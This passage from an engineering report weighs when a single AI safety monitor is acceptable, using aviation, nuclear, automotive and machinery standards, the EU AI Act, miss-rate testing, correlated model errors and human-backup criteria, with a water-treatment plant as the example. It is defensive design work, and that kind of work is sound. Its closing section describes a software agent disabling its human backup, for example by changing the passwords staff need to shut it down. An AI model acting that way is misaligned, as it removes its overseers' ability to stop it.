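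The FAA's limit of 1 in 1,000 for hidden failures would require more frequent testing. At 0.4 failures per million hours, the probability of a hidden failure reaches that limit after 2,500 hours, so staff would have to test the monitor about every 104 days.

A designer can also raise the safe failure fraction without making anything safer. If the monitor had 3.0 safe failures per million hours instead of 1.0, its fraction would be 3.6 ÷ 4.0, or 90%. The designer could then claim SIL 2, even though the monitor would have as many hidden dangerous failures as before and more false trips.

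For AI, the larger problem is that the fraction covers only random hardware failures, so it doesn't count a trained model's error in classifying a dangerous dose as safe. The standard's requirements for the development process are meant to prevent design mistakes, but they rely on engineers being able to specify what the software should do. A monitor could have a safe failure fraction of 99% and still miss one dangerous command in ten, which is too many even for SIL 1.

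### Cars and machinery

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, ranks hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. It uses two measures that are easy to confuse when the component is a monitor.

The single-point fault metric is the share of safety-related hardware failures, by rate, that cannot directly violate a safety goal, either because they are harmless on their own or because a safety mechanism covers them. The target is at least 99% for ASIL D and 97% for ASIL C, with 90% recommended for ASIL B. If the safety-related hardware behind an ASIL D function has 1,000 failures per billion hours, at most 10 of them can be dangerous and not covered by a safety mechanism.

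A fault in the monitor usually does no harm until the controller also fails. ISO 26262 therefore counts it under the latent-fault metric, which measures the share of remaining faults that are harmless or would be discovered. The targets are lower than for the first metric, at 90% for ASIL D, 80% for C and 60% for B. The first metric mostly shows how well a monitor covers the controller's hardware, while the latent-fault metric shows whether a monitor failure would be noticed. Like the safe failure fraction, neither measures the quality of a trained model's decisions.

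For machinery, ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels from "a" to "e", where "e" is the most demanding. It groups designs into categories:

- Categories B and 1 use one channel without regular automatic testing. They can reach levels "b" and "c" respectively, and Category 1 requires well-tried components.
- Category 2 uses one channel that separate equipment tests at intervals. It can reach level "d".
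- Categories 3 and 4 have to keep working after any single fault, which in practice means redundancy. Level "e" requires one of these.

A Category 2 channel can fail just after a test, and the failure can go undetected until the next one. ISO 13849-1 therefore usually calls for testing at least 100 times as often as demands occur. At the water plant, where one demand is expected every two years, that means 50 tests a year, or about one a week. The ratio is much harder to meet for a software agent that attempts something dangerous every hour, because its monitor would need a test every 36 seconds. ISO 13849-1 also allows testing at the moment of demand if the machine can still reach a safe condition before anyone is hurt.

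### The rules side by side

| Rule | Condition it turns on | What it means for a single check |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, section 25.1309 | Severity | Unacceptable if its failure alone would be catastrophic; further limits apply to hidden failures |
| U.S. nuclear single-failure criterion | Whether the item performs a protection function | Unacceptable, however unlikely the failure |
| NRC, digital common-cause failure | Whether a shared defect can be ruled out, handled, tolerated or shown to add little risk | One automatic design may be enough, with redundant channels and manual controls |
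| NASA | Whether engineers can design it out | Banned by default, with written exceptions |
| IEC 61508 | Share of failures that are safe or detected | Acceptable up to SIL 3, if the share is high enough |
| ISO 26262 | Share of hardware faults that are harmless, covered or revealed | No minimum number of channels, but targets rise with the ASIL |
| ISO 13849-1 | Required performance level | Acceptable up to level "d" with regular testing |

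A well-tested single channel could satisfy ISO 13849-1 in a factory, but the same hardware would be unacceptable as the only protection against a crash or a reactor accident. An engineer who cites one sector's standard to justify a single monitor should explain why that standard's condition for allowing one is the right condition for their system.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies across sectors. Its strictest technical duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A trained model that monitors chlorine dosing would probably count as high-risk.

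Article 14 requires designers to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

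The same article forbids anyone to act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule does not set a number of automatic checks, and it would not apply to the water plant.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers "may" achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so redundancy is one of several possible methods. The Act therefore doesn't forbid a sole automated monitor, but it also gives no threshold that would justify one.

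These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already regulates.

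Article 14 does not contain the three-level scale of oversight that Adelard attributes to the Act. The levels in that scale are defined by what a human does: command each task, approve key decisions, or supervise and intervene when needed. A company cannot comply with Article 14 simply by declaring that it has a "human in the loop".

### What safety bodies advise about monitors for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, comes closest to connecting IEC 61508 with machine learning. It classifies AI by its role and by how far existing safety methods can handle the technology. The water plant's controller would be outside the safety function but could increase the demands on it, while a trained monitor would be part of the safety function and need much stronger evidence. The report describes several protective designs, including redundant or diverse models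 and a supervising function that keeps the AI within safe limits. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, that would set requirements.

Aviation has no exemption for AI. Section 25.1309 applies to any equipment or system installed on the airplane, with listed exceptions, so an AI monitor must meet the limits on single and hidden failures. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggested that developers could monitor a model's output and switch to a traditional backup when necessary. EASA treats this as an extra layer for cases where the evidence about the model leaves too much risk. It published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025.

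Nuclear advice is more cautious. The UK, Canadian and U.S. regulators jointly published considerations for nuclear AI in September 2024, and Adelard's 2026 study for the UK regulator covers monitors in more detail. Adelard judges that AI will most likely not be an option in certain highly critical applications. It recommends developing assurance methods for AI that informs, advises or has limited control before attempting full autonomy, and lists safety monitoring of autonomous AI as needing more research.

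UK nuclear operators also have to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Adelard points out that showing that an AI component's outputs are safely bounded does not meet this test, since the same bounds would make a random number generator safe. The operator has to show that using AI is preferable to a conventional alternative. By the same reasoning, an operator whose single monitor keeps the risk tolerable still has to explain why adding a second would not be reasonably practicable.

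### Fixed rules against calculated risk

Engineers disagree about whether a rule should count safeguards or estimate risk. The argument has already changed several of the rules above.

The case for counting channels is strongest when nobody can estimate the probabilities of failure. A reviewer can check a drawing for a second channel without trusting anyone's failure rate. Estimates usually come from the organisation that wants approval, and they can be badly wrong, like the figure of 1 in 100 billion in the Therac-25's fault tree. They are even harder to make for AI, because, as Adelard warns, changing a model's data or training will alter its behaviour in ways that nobody can feasibly predict. A miss rate measured before an update may therefore not hold afterwards, whereas a separate limit switch will work as it did before.

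Supporters of calculated risk reply that counting channels treats all failures alike. A fixed rule can demand a second channel to guard against a fault that would occur once in 100,000 years, yet accept two channels that run the same flawed program. Extra channels also add connections and cause more false trips. The right amount of effort also depends on the consequences of failure. The NRC contrasts a reactor's trip system with the chiller that cools its control room. If the chiller fails, operators have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the plant down if necessary, so the chiller does not need as rigorous an analysis as the trip system.

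The FAA faced a similar dispute while drafting its 2024 rule. It first proposed limiting the probability of each significant hidden failure to 1 in 1,000, unless this was impractical. The avionics manufacturer Garmin objected that the limit would apply even if an accident required four or five failures together. The FAA moved the general limit to its guidance, as one possible way to comply, and kept a binding limit for catastrophes that result from two failures. It also required "fault tolerance" where the European rule requires "redundancy", because manufacturers might read "redundancy" as an instruction to use a particular design.

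Regulators combine the two approaches. The FAA bans single failures that would be catastrophic and also limits the overall probability of catastrophic failures. The NRC requires redundant channels to protect against random failures and allows risk calculations for design defects that the channels share. Regulators can also set a minimum accuracy for a device if they can compare it with a trusted measurement, as with glucose sensors for insulin pumps.

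The most useful calculation for a sole AI monitor does not depend on the monitor's claimed performance. The NRC accepts an analysis that sets the probability of the common-cause failure to 1 and calculates how much the risk rises. The water plant's owner could do the same by assuming that the monitor never works. The operator would then face 0.5 dangerous doses a year. If the owner borrowed the NRC's limit of one in a million per year, which is meant for core damage, the operator could fail to stop no more than 1 in 500,000 of them. Nobody could demonstrate such a low failure rate, so the plant depends on its monitor and needs either strong evidence that the monitor works or a second check.

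The answer would be different if dangerous commands came once in 100,000 years. Even if the monitor never worked, an operator who failed one time in twenty would then let one through only once in two million years on average. A risk calculation is convincing here because it holds under the worst assumption about the AI. When the result depends on a very low miss rate that nobody has measured, a fixed requirement for a second check is the safer rule.

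### Conditions that the rules share

Five conditions recur across these rules. No rule contains all five in the same form, but together they describe when regulators and standards bodies have accepted a single check.

1. The possible harm is limited. The FAA draws the line at catastrophe, IEC 61508 stops at SIL 3 for one channel, and ISO 13849-1 stops at level "d". The water plant could limit the harm physically by fitting a dosing pump too small to deliver a lethal dose.

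2. The system can reach a safe state. Article 14 requires a way to halt a high-risk AI system safely, and at level "d" a Category 2 machine has to enter a safe state when a test finds a fault. An airliner in flight cannot simply stop, which helps to explain why aviation is so strict.

3. Failures reveal themselves. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 give credit for faults that self-tests detect. Where a dangerous failure would otherwise stay hidden, the FAA requires manufacturers to schedule mandatory maintenance checks as necessary. For an AI monitor, these checks have to include dangerous cases that the model should recognise.

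4. There is enough time to respond. For a single channel in frequent use, IEC 61508 counts self-tests only if the system can find a fault and reach safety before harm occurs, or if it runs the tests at least 100 times as often as demands arise. The NRC accepts manual action only within an adequate time, and the FAA requires warnings that allow the crew to act promptly.

5. A second check is not practicable. The FAA requires proof of this for catastrophes that involve two failures, of which one could stay hidden. NASA expects engineers to try to design the single failure point out, and the UK's ALARP test leads to the same question. IEC 61508 is an exception, since a single channel that meets its limits needs no such proof. At the water plant, the flow-based check described earlier is simple enough that the owner would find it hard to argue that a second check is impracticable.

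## Measuring how often the monitor misses and what a second one would add

A monitor can miss a dangerous command because it is broken or offline, or because it is running but fails to detect the danger. These failures need different tests. An annual check of the wiring and the switch will not reveal that a trained model misjudges slow overdoses. Running a copy of the model in an office on a thousand recorded overdoses can reveal that, but it will not find a stuck switch at the plant.

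If *u* is the share of time in which the monitor cannot act, and *m* is the share of dangerous commands that it fails to recognise while running, then:

miss rate = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*

When both are small, this is close to *u* + *m*.

### Time spent broken or offline

For hidden hardware failures, engineers work out *u* from the failure rate and the time between tests. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derive the formula behind the SIL calculation for the water plant. Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and staff test the monitor fully every τ hours and repair whatever they find. The probability that the monitor has failed by *t* hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when it is small. It climbs in almost a straight line from zero just after one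 test to λτ just before the next, so the average is half of that:

average probability of failure on demand = λτ ÷ 2

The plant's monitor has 0.4 hidden failures per million hours and is tested annually, which gives the earlier probability of 1 in 570, or 0.18%. The probability is twice as high just before each test.

The plant cannot check this failure rate from its own records, because one monitor would fail only about once in 285 years. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with a rate five times higher, in which a single component would pass about 56 annual tests before failing one. A site with 25 such components could expect a failure roughly every two years. Useful estimates of failure rates therefore come from the combined records of many similar units.

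If a self-test finds a failure within seconds, the monitor is out of action only until somebody repairs it, so the contribution to *u* is the failure rate times the repair time. The self-tests on the plant's monitor detect 0.6 dangerous failures per million hours. If repairs take 24 hours, these failures disable the monitor for 0.0014% of the time, which is negligible. Waiting a month for a spare part would raise this to 0.04%, and repairing hidden failures after a test has found them would add another 0.03%. The owner can avoid both by running the plant on the fixed dose during repairs, because the AI controller then makes no demands on the monitor.

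Outages also add to the miss rate. A monitor running on a cloud service with 99.5% availability is offline 0.5% of the time, nearly three times the figure for hidden hardware failures. The plant can avoid these misses by switching to the fixed dose whenever it loses the monitor's signal, which turns each outage into a false trip.

Staff can also inject simulated dangerous commands into the working monitor to see whether it trips. Doing this weekly would cut the 0.18% to about 0.003% if the commands exercised every part of the monitor, but most exercise only some parts. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Partial Proof Testing Example* calculates the effect of partial testing on a shutdown valve, using illustrative failure rates. With a full test every four years, the valve fails on 3.2% of demands. Adding a partial test every three months, which can find just over half of the failures,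 lowers this to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests could not lower it below 1.4%, because the other failures can go undetected for up to four years, until the next full test.

Suppose an injected case at the water plant tests the monitor's inputs and software but does not move the switch, and the switch accounts for a quarter of the hidden failures. Weekly injection then gives an average of 0.046%, nearly all of it from the switch. To lower that average, staff have to test the switch more often.

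HSE also gives a rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1, so that a test is likely to reveal a dangerous failure before a real demand occurs. With 0.5 demands a year and an annual test, the water plant's figure is 0.5, which is too high. Quarterly tests would reduce it to 0.125 and weekly tests to about 0.01.

### Dangerous commands that the monitor does not recognise

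The way to measure *m* is to present many dangerous cases and count the misses. If the true miss rate is *q*, the probability that the monitor catches all of *n* cases is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 2%, *n* has to be large enough that a monitor with a 2% miss rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

0.98^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 = 148.3

The plant therefore needs 149 cases without a miss. A quick approximation for 95% confidence is 3 divided by the target miss rate.

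| Miss rate to rule out | Cases without a miss, 95% confidence | Cases without a miss, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Engineers tested the computer-based protection system at the UK's Sizewell B nuclear power station on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*).

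The water plant's 2% limit has to cover both kinds of miss. If hidden hardware failures account for 0.18%, the monitor can fail to recognise at most about 1.83% of dangerous commands, and showing this takes 163 cases without a miss instead of 149.

A test that allows no misses also rejects many good monitors. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1%, half the permitted 2%, would get through 149 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) covers testing when the true failure rate is about half the permitted one and the tester wants to limit both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. For the plant, a test of 1,000 cases that allows up to 12 misses would still give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 2%, and the monitor with the 1% miss rate would pass it about four times in five.

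If the monitor misses a case, the owner may want to fix the fault and repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, point out that a system will eventually pass if its owner repeats the test often enough, even if nobody fixes anything. They studied a reactor protection system that had to handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. If it failed on the 1,000th, they would require another 5,635 failure-free demands after the repair, compared with 2,033 if it failed on the last, because an early failure suggests that the software is poor.

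Their calculation counts tests run before the repair as evidence, and assumes that the repair introduces no serious new fault. That assumption is often reasonable for a corrected line of code, but not for a retrained model, whose behaviour can change on any input. The owner of a retrained monitor should therefore restart the test count from zero.

Littlewood and Wright also object that a confidence bound does not answer the practical question of whether the system will work throughout its life. They propose calculating the probability of no failures over a given number of future demands. If the owner initially treats every miss rate as equally likely, a monitor that has caught all 149 cases has a 150 ÷ 160, or 94%, chance of catching all ten dangerous commands expected in twenty years. The 6% chance of at least one miss is easier to explain to the plant's customers than a 2% bound on the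 miss rate at 95% confidence.

### Why the test cases have to resemble real demands

These numbers are valid only if the test cases come from the same distribution as real demands. Bishop and Povyakalo list this among the conditions in IEC 61508, along with independent test runs and a reliable way to tell whether each run failed. The last condition is easy to meet at a reactor, where every simulated accident should cause a trip, and at the water plant, where anyone can see that 8 mg/L is an overdose. It is harder to meet for a software agent, because somebody has to judge whether each series of steps was dangerous.

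Bishop and Povyakalo show how much the distribution of demands matters with an example of 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five types of demand. If the mix matches real operation, the tests support a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. One type received only six tests because the testers expected it to make up 0.2% of demands. If it actually makes up 10.2%, the bound rises to 4%, because six tests without a failure cannot rule out a 39% failure rate for that type, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%.

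Adding tests where the mix is uncertain fixes this. An extra 300 tests of the rare type lower the bound to 0.22%, and an extra 300 of each type return it to 0.1%, where it stays even if any one type's share is 10 percentage points higher than expected.

The same could happen at the water plant. Suppose 140 of its 149 test cases are sudden jumps in the dose and nine are slow increases, but half of the real dangerous commands are slow increases. The tests would then support only a miss rate below about 14%. Few plants would know the true mix in advance, since they see so few dangerous commands.

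Near-copies cause a similar problem. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies this kind of test to programs that sort cases into two classes, as a monitor does, and assumes for convenience that every run has the same probability of failure. If a tester makes 149 versions of one overdose by changing the time of day, the monitor will probably catch all of them or miss all of them, so the tester has in effect tested one overdose.

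### What makes AI monitors harder to measure

Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values, such as doses just above and just below the limit, because they can predict what the program does in between. Adelard warns that this approach can fail for AI components, which have shown defects far from any boundary a tester would think to check. A monitor that catches doses of 5 mg/L and 10 mg/L might miss one of 7 mg/L when the water is unusually cold. Testers therefore have to rely on large random samples, which give no assurance about inputs outside the sample.

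Inputs outside the training data are the most worrying of these. Plant faults and broken sensors make up a tiny fraction of operating records, but people often need the monitor most when they occur. Developers commonly split one dataset into a training part and a test part, so if the records contain no sensor faults, the monitor scores well without having been trained or tested on any. Adelard suggests including extra examples of dangerous events in the training data. If the test data also contain extra examples, the tester has to reweight the results to match real demands.

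The owner has to count the monitor's misses among the cases it scored. Confidence scores cannot reduce the sample sizes this requires, because they are not probabilities. A monitor can report 98% confidence in each decision without having a 2% miss rate.

A measured miss rate also goes out of date. Sensors degrade, and a plant may change its water source or operating pattern. Adelard calls this data drift and considers AI systems more prone to it than conventional software, because they perform best on the inputs most common in training. Training on a narrower range of data can improve accuracy at first but make the model more vulnerable to drift. A monitor can therefore get worse while every part of it works as designed, and neither self-tests nor injecting the same test case each time will reveal the decline. The plant needs fresh test cases that reflect its current water and sensors.

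Updates can require a lot of retesting. Adelard expects any change to the training process, even reordering the training data, to require complete revalidation. If a supplier updates the water plant's monitor every month, the owner needs 149 clean cases each time, or 1,788 a year. Freezing the version may take less work, provided the supplier allows it and does not change the model without notice.

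### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that raises an alarm on every command has a miss rate of zero but is useless, so the miss rate is informative only alongside the false alarm rate. Developers often report recall, the share of dangerous cases that a monitor catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are genuine. The miss rate while the monitor is running is 1 minus the recall.

Precision depends heavily on how rare dangerous commands are. Suppose the water plant's controller issues a command every ten minutes, or 52,560 a year, and the monitor wrongly trips on one safe command in 1,000. If it trips about 53 times a year on safe commands and once every two years on a dangerous one, fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. The same monitor could have shown a precision above 99% in a supplier's tests if half the test cases were dangerous.

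False trips can also cause misses. If an operator bypasses the monitor for an hour after each false trip to get the controller running again, the monitor is offline for 53 hours a year, or 0.6% of the time, more than three times the contribution from hidden hardware failures. An owner who makes the monitor more sensitive may therefore get little of the expected benefit. Halving the 2% miss rate would prevent one unprotected event in 200 years, but if the added sensitivity produced five times as many false trips and the operator kept bypassing the monitor, the extra time offline would cancel the gain.

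### A second monitor at the water plant

With 0.5 demands a year and a 2% miss rate, the monitor leaves an average of 0.01 unprotected events a year, or one a century. An unprotected event is a dangerous command that no automatic check acts on, so only the operator can prevent harm. The probability of at least one unprotected event in twenty years is about 18%.

Suppose the owner adds a second monitor that also has a 2% miss rate, and either monitor can force the fixed dose. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same demand 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02).

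Engineers allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model, which Lundteigen and Rausand describe for hardware. It assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures come from causes that defeat both units, and that the rest are independent. Applied to misses, with *q* as the miss rate of each monitor, it gives:

both miss = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

With β at 10%, this is 0.002 + 0.018², or about 0.23%.

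| Share of misses with a common cause | Both monitors miss | Unprotected events per year | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 0.0002 | 5,000 years |
| 10% | 0.23% | 0.0012 | 860 years |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.005 | 200 years |
| All | 2% | 0.01 | 100 years |

A modest shared fraction removes most of the benefit predicted by multiplying the monitors' miss rates. When the shared fraction is 10%, shared causes account for 86% of the cases that both monitors miss. Adding a third monitor with the same shared weaknesses would leave the combined miss rate at about 0.2%, so the owner would gain more by reducing the shared causes.

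The owner could measure the joint miss rate directly by running both monitors on the same dangerous cases. Supporting the 0.04% figure at 95% confidence would take about 7,500 cases with none missed by both, and even 0.23% would take about 1,300. The lower the claimed rate, the more cases are needed. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, argues that no experiment can justify the independence assumption for software that has to be extremely reliable, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

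### Programs written independently

Before AI monitors existed, engineers had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail independently. This method, called N-version programming, runs the versions together and usually takes the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

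Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of an extensively tested reference program.

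Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

Different programmers had misunderstood the same parts of the problem. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong when numerical precision is limited. Others checked only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that explained these mistakes, and the common faults they analysed involved programs from both universities.

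Their results also show that the benefit of a second program depends heavily on which two are paired. Program 8 failed on 323 cases, and program 20 failed on every one of them, so adding program 20 as a backup would have caught none of program 8's failures. Program 24 failed on 260 cases, but never on the same case as program 8. A team choosing either program as a backup for program 8 could not have known whether it would help without testing the pair.

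The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts. They did not claim that their result would hold for every application, or that using several versions was useless. After supporters of the method attacked the study, Knight and Leveson disputed the critics' account of it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

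Cost used to discourage companies from writing several versions. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people have started experimenting with multiple versions again. But if one language model writes both versions, any misconception about the problem could end up in both.

### Shared errors between language models

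*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Errors matched more often between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They also matched more often between more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

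One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

However, these percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they are not values of β. A safety engineer needs to know how often both are wrong. Most monitors answer only "dangerous" or "safe", so two monitors that both miss a dangerous command have given the same wrong answer. Their agreement rate would be 100% regardless of how often both missed.

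*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that comes closer, dividing the number of times two models give the same wrong answer by the number of times at least one of them is wrong. It then compares the result with other models' answers to the same questions, since an attractive wrong option can mislead models that have little else in common. That comparison helps explain why models fail together, but it makes no difference to a water plant whether two monitors miss an overdose because they share training data or because the case is difficult for any model.

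*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of questions. Two models with independent errors would both be wrong on the same share if each was wrong on about one question in eight.

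How monitors are combined matters as much as how many there are. A majority vote suppresses false alarms but misses whatever most of the monitors miss. If any one of 15 monitors can force a trip, the system misses a command only when all 15 miss it, but it also trips on every monitor's false alarms.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data did not lower the models' average. If the misses of the water plant's two monitors were correlated at 0.77, both would miss the same 1.5% or so of demands. This is only an illustration, because a forecasting error is not the same as a missed danger, and an unexpected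 event will make most forecasters wrong at once.

None of these studies tested safety monitors on dangerous commands, so their results cannot be used to estimate β for the plant. But they do show that independence is a poor assumption for two monitors based on language models. Until the owner has measured β for the pair, it is more prudent to base decisions on the 50% row of the table than on the 10% row, and even 50% could be optimistic if both products use the same base model.

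### When a second monitor is worth its complexity

If β is the fraction of misses that have a common cause, a second monitor of equal quality reduces unprotected events by a factor of roughly 1 ÷ β, unless β is very small. When half of the misses have a common cause, the second monitor halves the number of unprotected events, and the owner could get the same result by halving the first monitor's miss rate. The second monitor is worth buying if its total cost, including false trips, maintenance and tests after each update, is less than the cost of that improvement. If each monitor trips wrongly 53 times a year and either can force the fixed dose, the plant could have up to 106 false trips a year.

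The case for a second monitor is stronger when it works differently from the first. Preckshot distinguishes six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. A second language model with a different prompt adds little diversity of any kind. The flow-based dose check suggested for the plant adds several kinds, because it reads different instruments and uses a single division instead of a trained model. An engineer can also list most of the ways it could fail, which makes a low β easier to defend. Its false-alarm rate must still be measured separately, because a noisy flow meter could trip it often.

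Two monitors can also reveal each other's misses. When they disagree, one is wrong, and staff can find out which. With a single monitor, a miss may go unnoticed if it causes no visible harm. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that ran two programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. Stopping on disagreement works well where a safe state is available and false stops are tolerable, but it does not help when both programs make the same mistake.

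Maintenance can cancel much of the gain from a second monitor. Lundteigen and Rausand consider two units that each have one hidden failure per million hours, are tested once a year and take a month to repair. If we ignore failures with a shared cause, hidden failures disable both units at once only 0.0026% of the time. But if staff disconnect both units whenever they repair one, the plant is unprotected for another 0.15% of the time, more than fifty times as much. The owner should therefore install the second monitor so that staff can leave it running while they work on the first.

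The flow-based check is worth adding at the water plant because it covers the sensor failure that could defeat the first monitor, and it is cheap to run. A second AI monitor would be harder to justify unless tests on the same dangerous cases showed that it catches most of what the first one misses. Neither would be worth much if dangerous commands occurred only once in 100,000 years.

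## What a human backup must show before it counts

If the water plant's monitor misses a dangerous command, the operator has 40 minutes to notice the overdose, work out what is wrong and shut off the pump. Showing that the operator would do this in time takes the owner much more work than stating it in a design document.

Nuclear plants face the same problem. Some US plants relied on staff to operate valves and switches by hand during a fire, sometimes without approval, instead of separating their redundant cables as the fire rules require. In 2007 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published NUREG-1852, a guide with criteria for judging these actions. Attachment A to the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016) applies similar ideas to any manual action that a plant's safety analysis relies on, and adds a four-phase method for checking them. Both documents are guidance for the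 agency's reviewers, not law. The agency wrote them for reactors, so applying them to AI is reasoning by analogy.

### Feasible actions and reliable actions

In its fire guide, the NRC calls an action feasible if staff can complete it in the time available. A feasible action is reliable if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under somewhat varying conditions. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown only that the action is feasible.

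A human backup's action includes diagnosing the problem, deciding to act, fetching tools, travelling to the right place, turning the switch and checking afterwards that the action worked. A company that times only the press of a stop button leaves out most of what a human backup has to do.

The NRC measures the time available from the cue, the sign that prompts someone to act. If an alarm sounds promptly, the cue comes almost as soon as the danger starts. If the monitor doesn't sound an alarm, the danger may grow for some time before anyone sees a sign of it. The water plant's 40 minutes start with the dangerous dose, so any delay before the cue leaves less time to act.

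The guide also separates preventive actions, which staff take as soon as they know about a fire, from reactive actions, which they take after equipment has malfunctioned. Preventive actions need little diagnosis because the fire is the cue. Similarly, staff at the water plant would switch to the fixed dose as soon as they learn the monitor is offline. Responding to a silent miss is a reactive action and takes longer, because the operator first has to discover that something is wrong. The NRC advises plants to assume that the equipment fails at the moment that leaves the least time to respond.

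The evidence needed depends on how much time staff have and how complicated the task is. If they have several hours for a simple task, a short justification may be enough. If they have tens of minutes at most for a complicated one, the NRC expects a much more rigorous analysis, and accepts that the action may not be justifiable under its criteria at all.

### The criteria

The table gives the NRC's criteria for fires, with a possible equivalent for AI systems.

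| Criterion | In a nuclear plant fire | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate time | Staff can diagnose the problem and finish the action before harm occurs, with time to spare | The estimate assumes the fastest harm the AI system could cause |
| Environment | Heat, smoke, radiation, noise and darkness do not stop staff from reaching the place or working there | The person can act from wherever they are likely to be, including at home at night |
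| Working equipment | The fire cannot disable what staff need, and they know where to find keys, ladders and masks | The stop control works without the AI system or the monitor, and staff have valid passwords |
| Indications | Instruments show what to do and whether it worked | The person can see what the AI system is doing without relying on the monitor |
| Communications | Radios and phones work in noisy areas and with masks on | Staff can reach each other if an outage stops both the monitor and the company's messaging service |
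| Procedures | Staff have clear written steps that they can find quickly | The steps give the reading or event that requires action, and allow the person to act without asking permission |
| Training | Everyone who may have to act has practised, and can cope when events depart from the plan | Staff practise on cases where the monitor reports that all is well |
| Staffing | Every shift has enough qualified people, without conflicting duties | One person does not supervise more systems than they could stop at once |
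| Demonstrations | A crew performs the action against the clock, and crews repeat the complex ones | Staff hold drills in which the monitor stays silent, and repeat them after changes |

The equipment criterion matters because a fire can disable a manual control as well as an automatic one. Stray currents from damaged cables can make a motor overtighten a valve so that nobody can turn it by hand. The NRC therefore generally gives no credit for actions that use equipment exposed to the fire. An AI system could similarly disable its human backup if the stop command had to pass through the system's own server, or if a software agent had permission to change the passwords that staff need to shut it down. For the same reason, the water plant's hand control has to bypass the monitor's switch.

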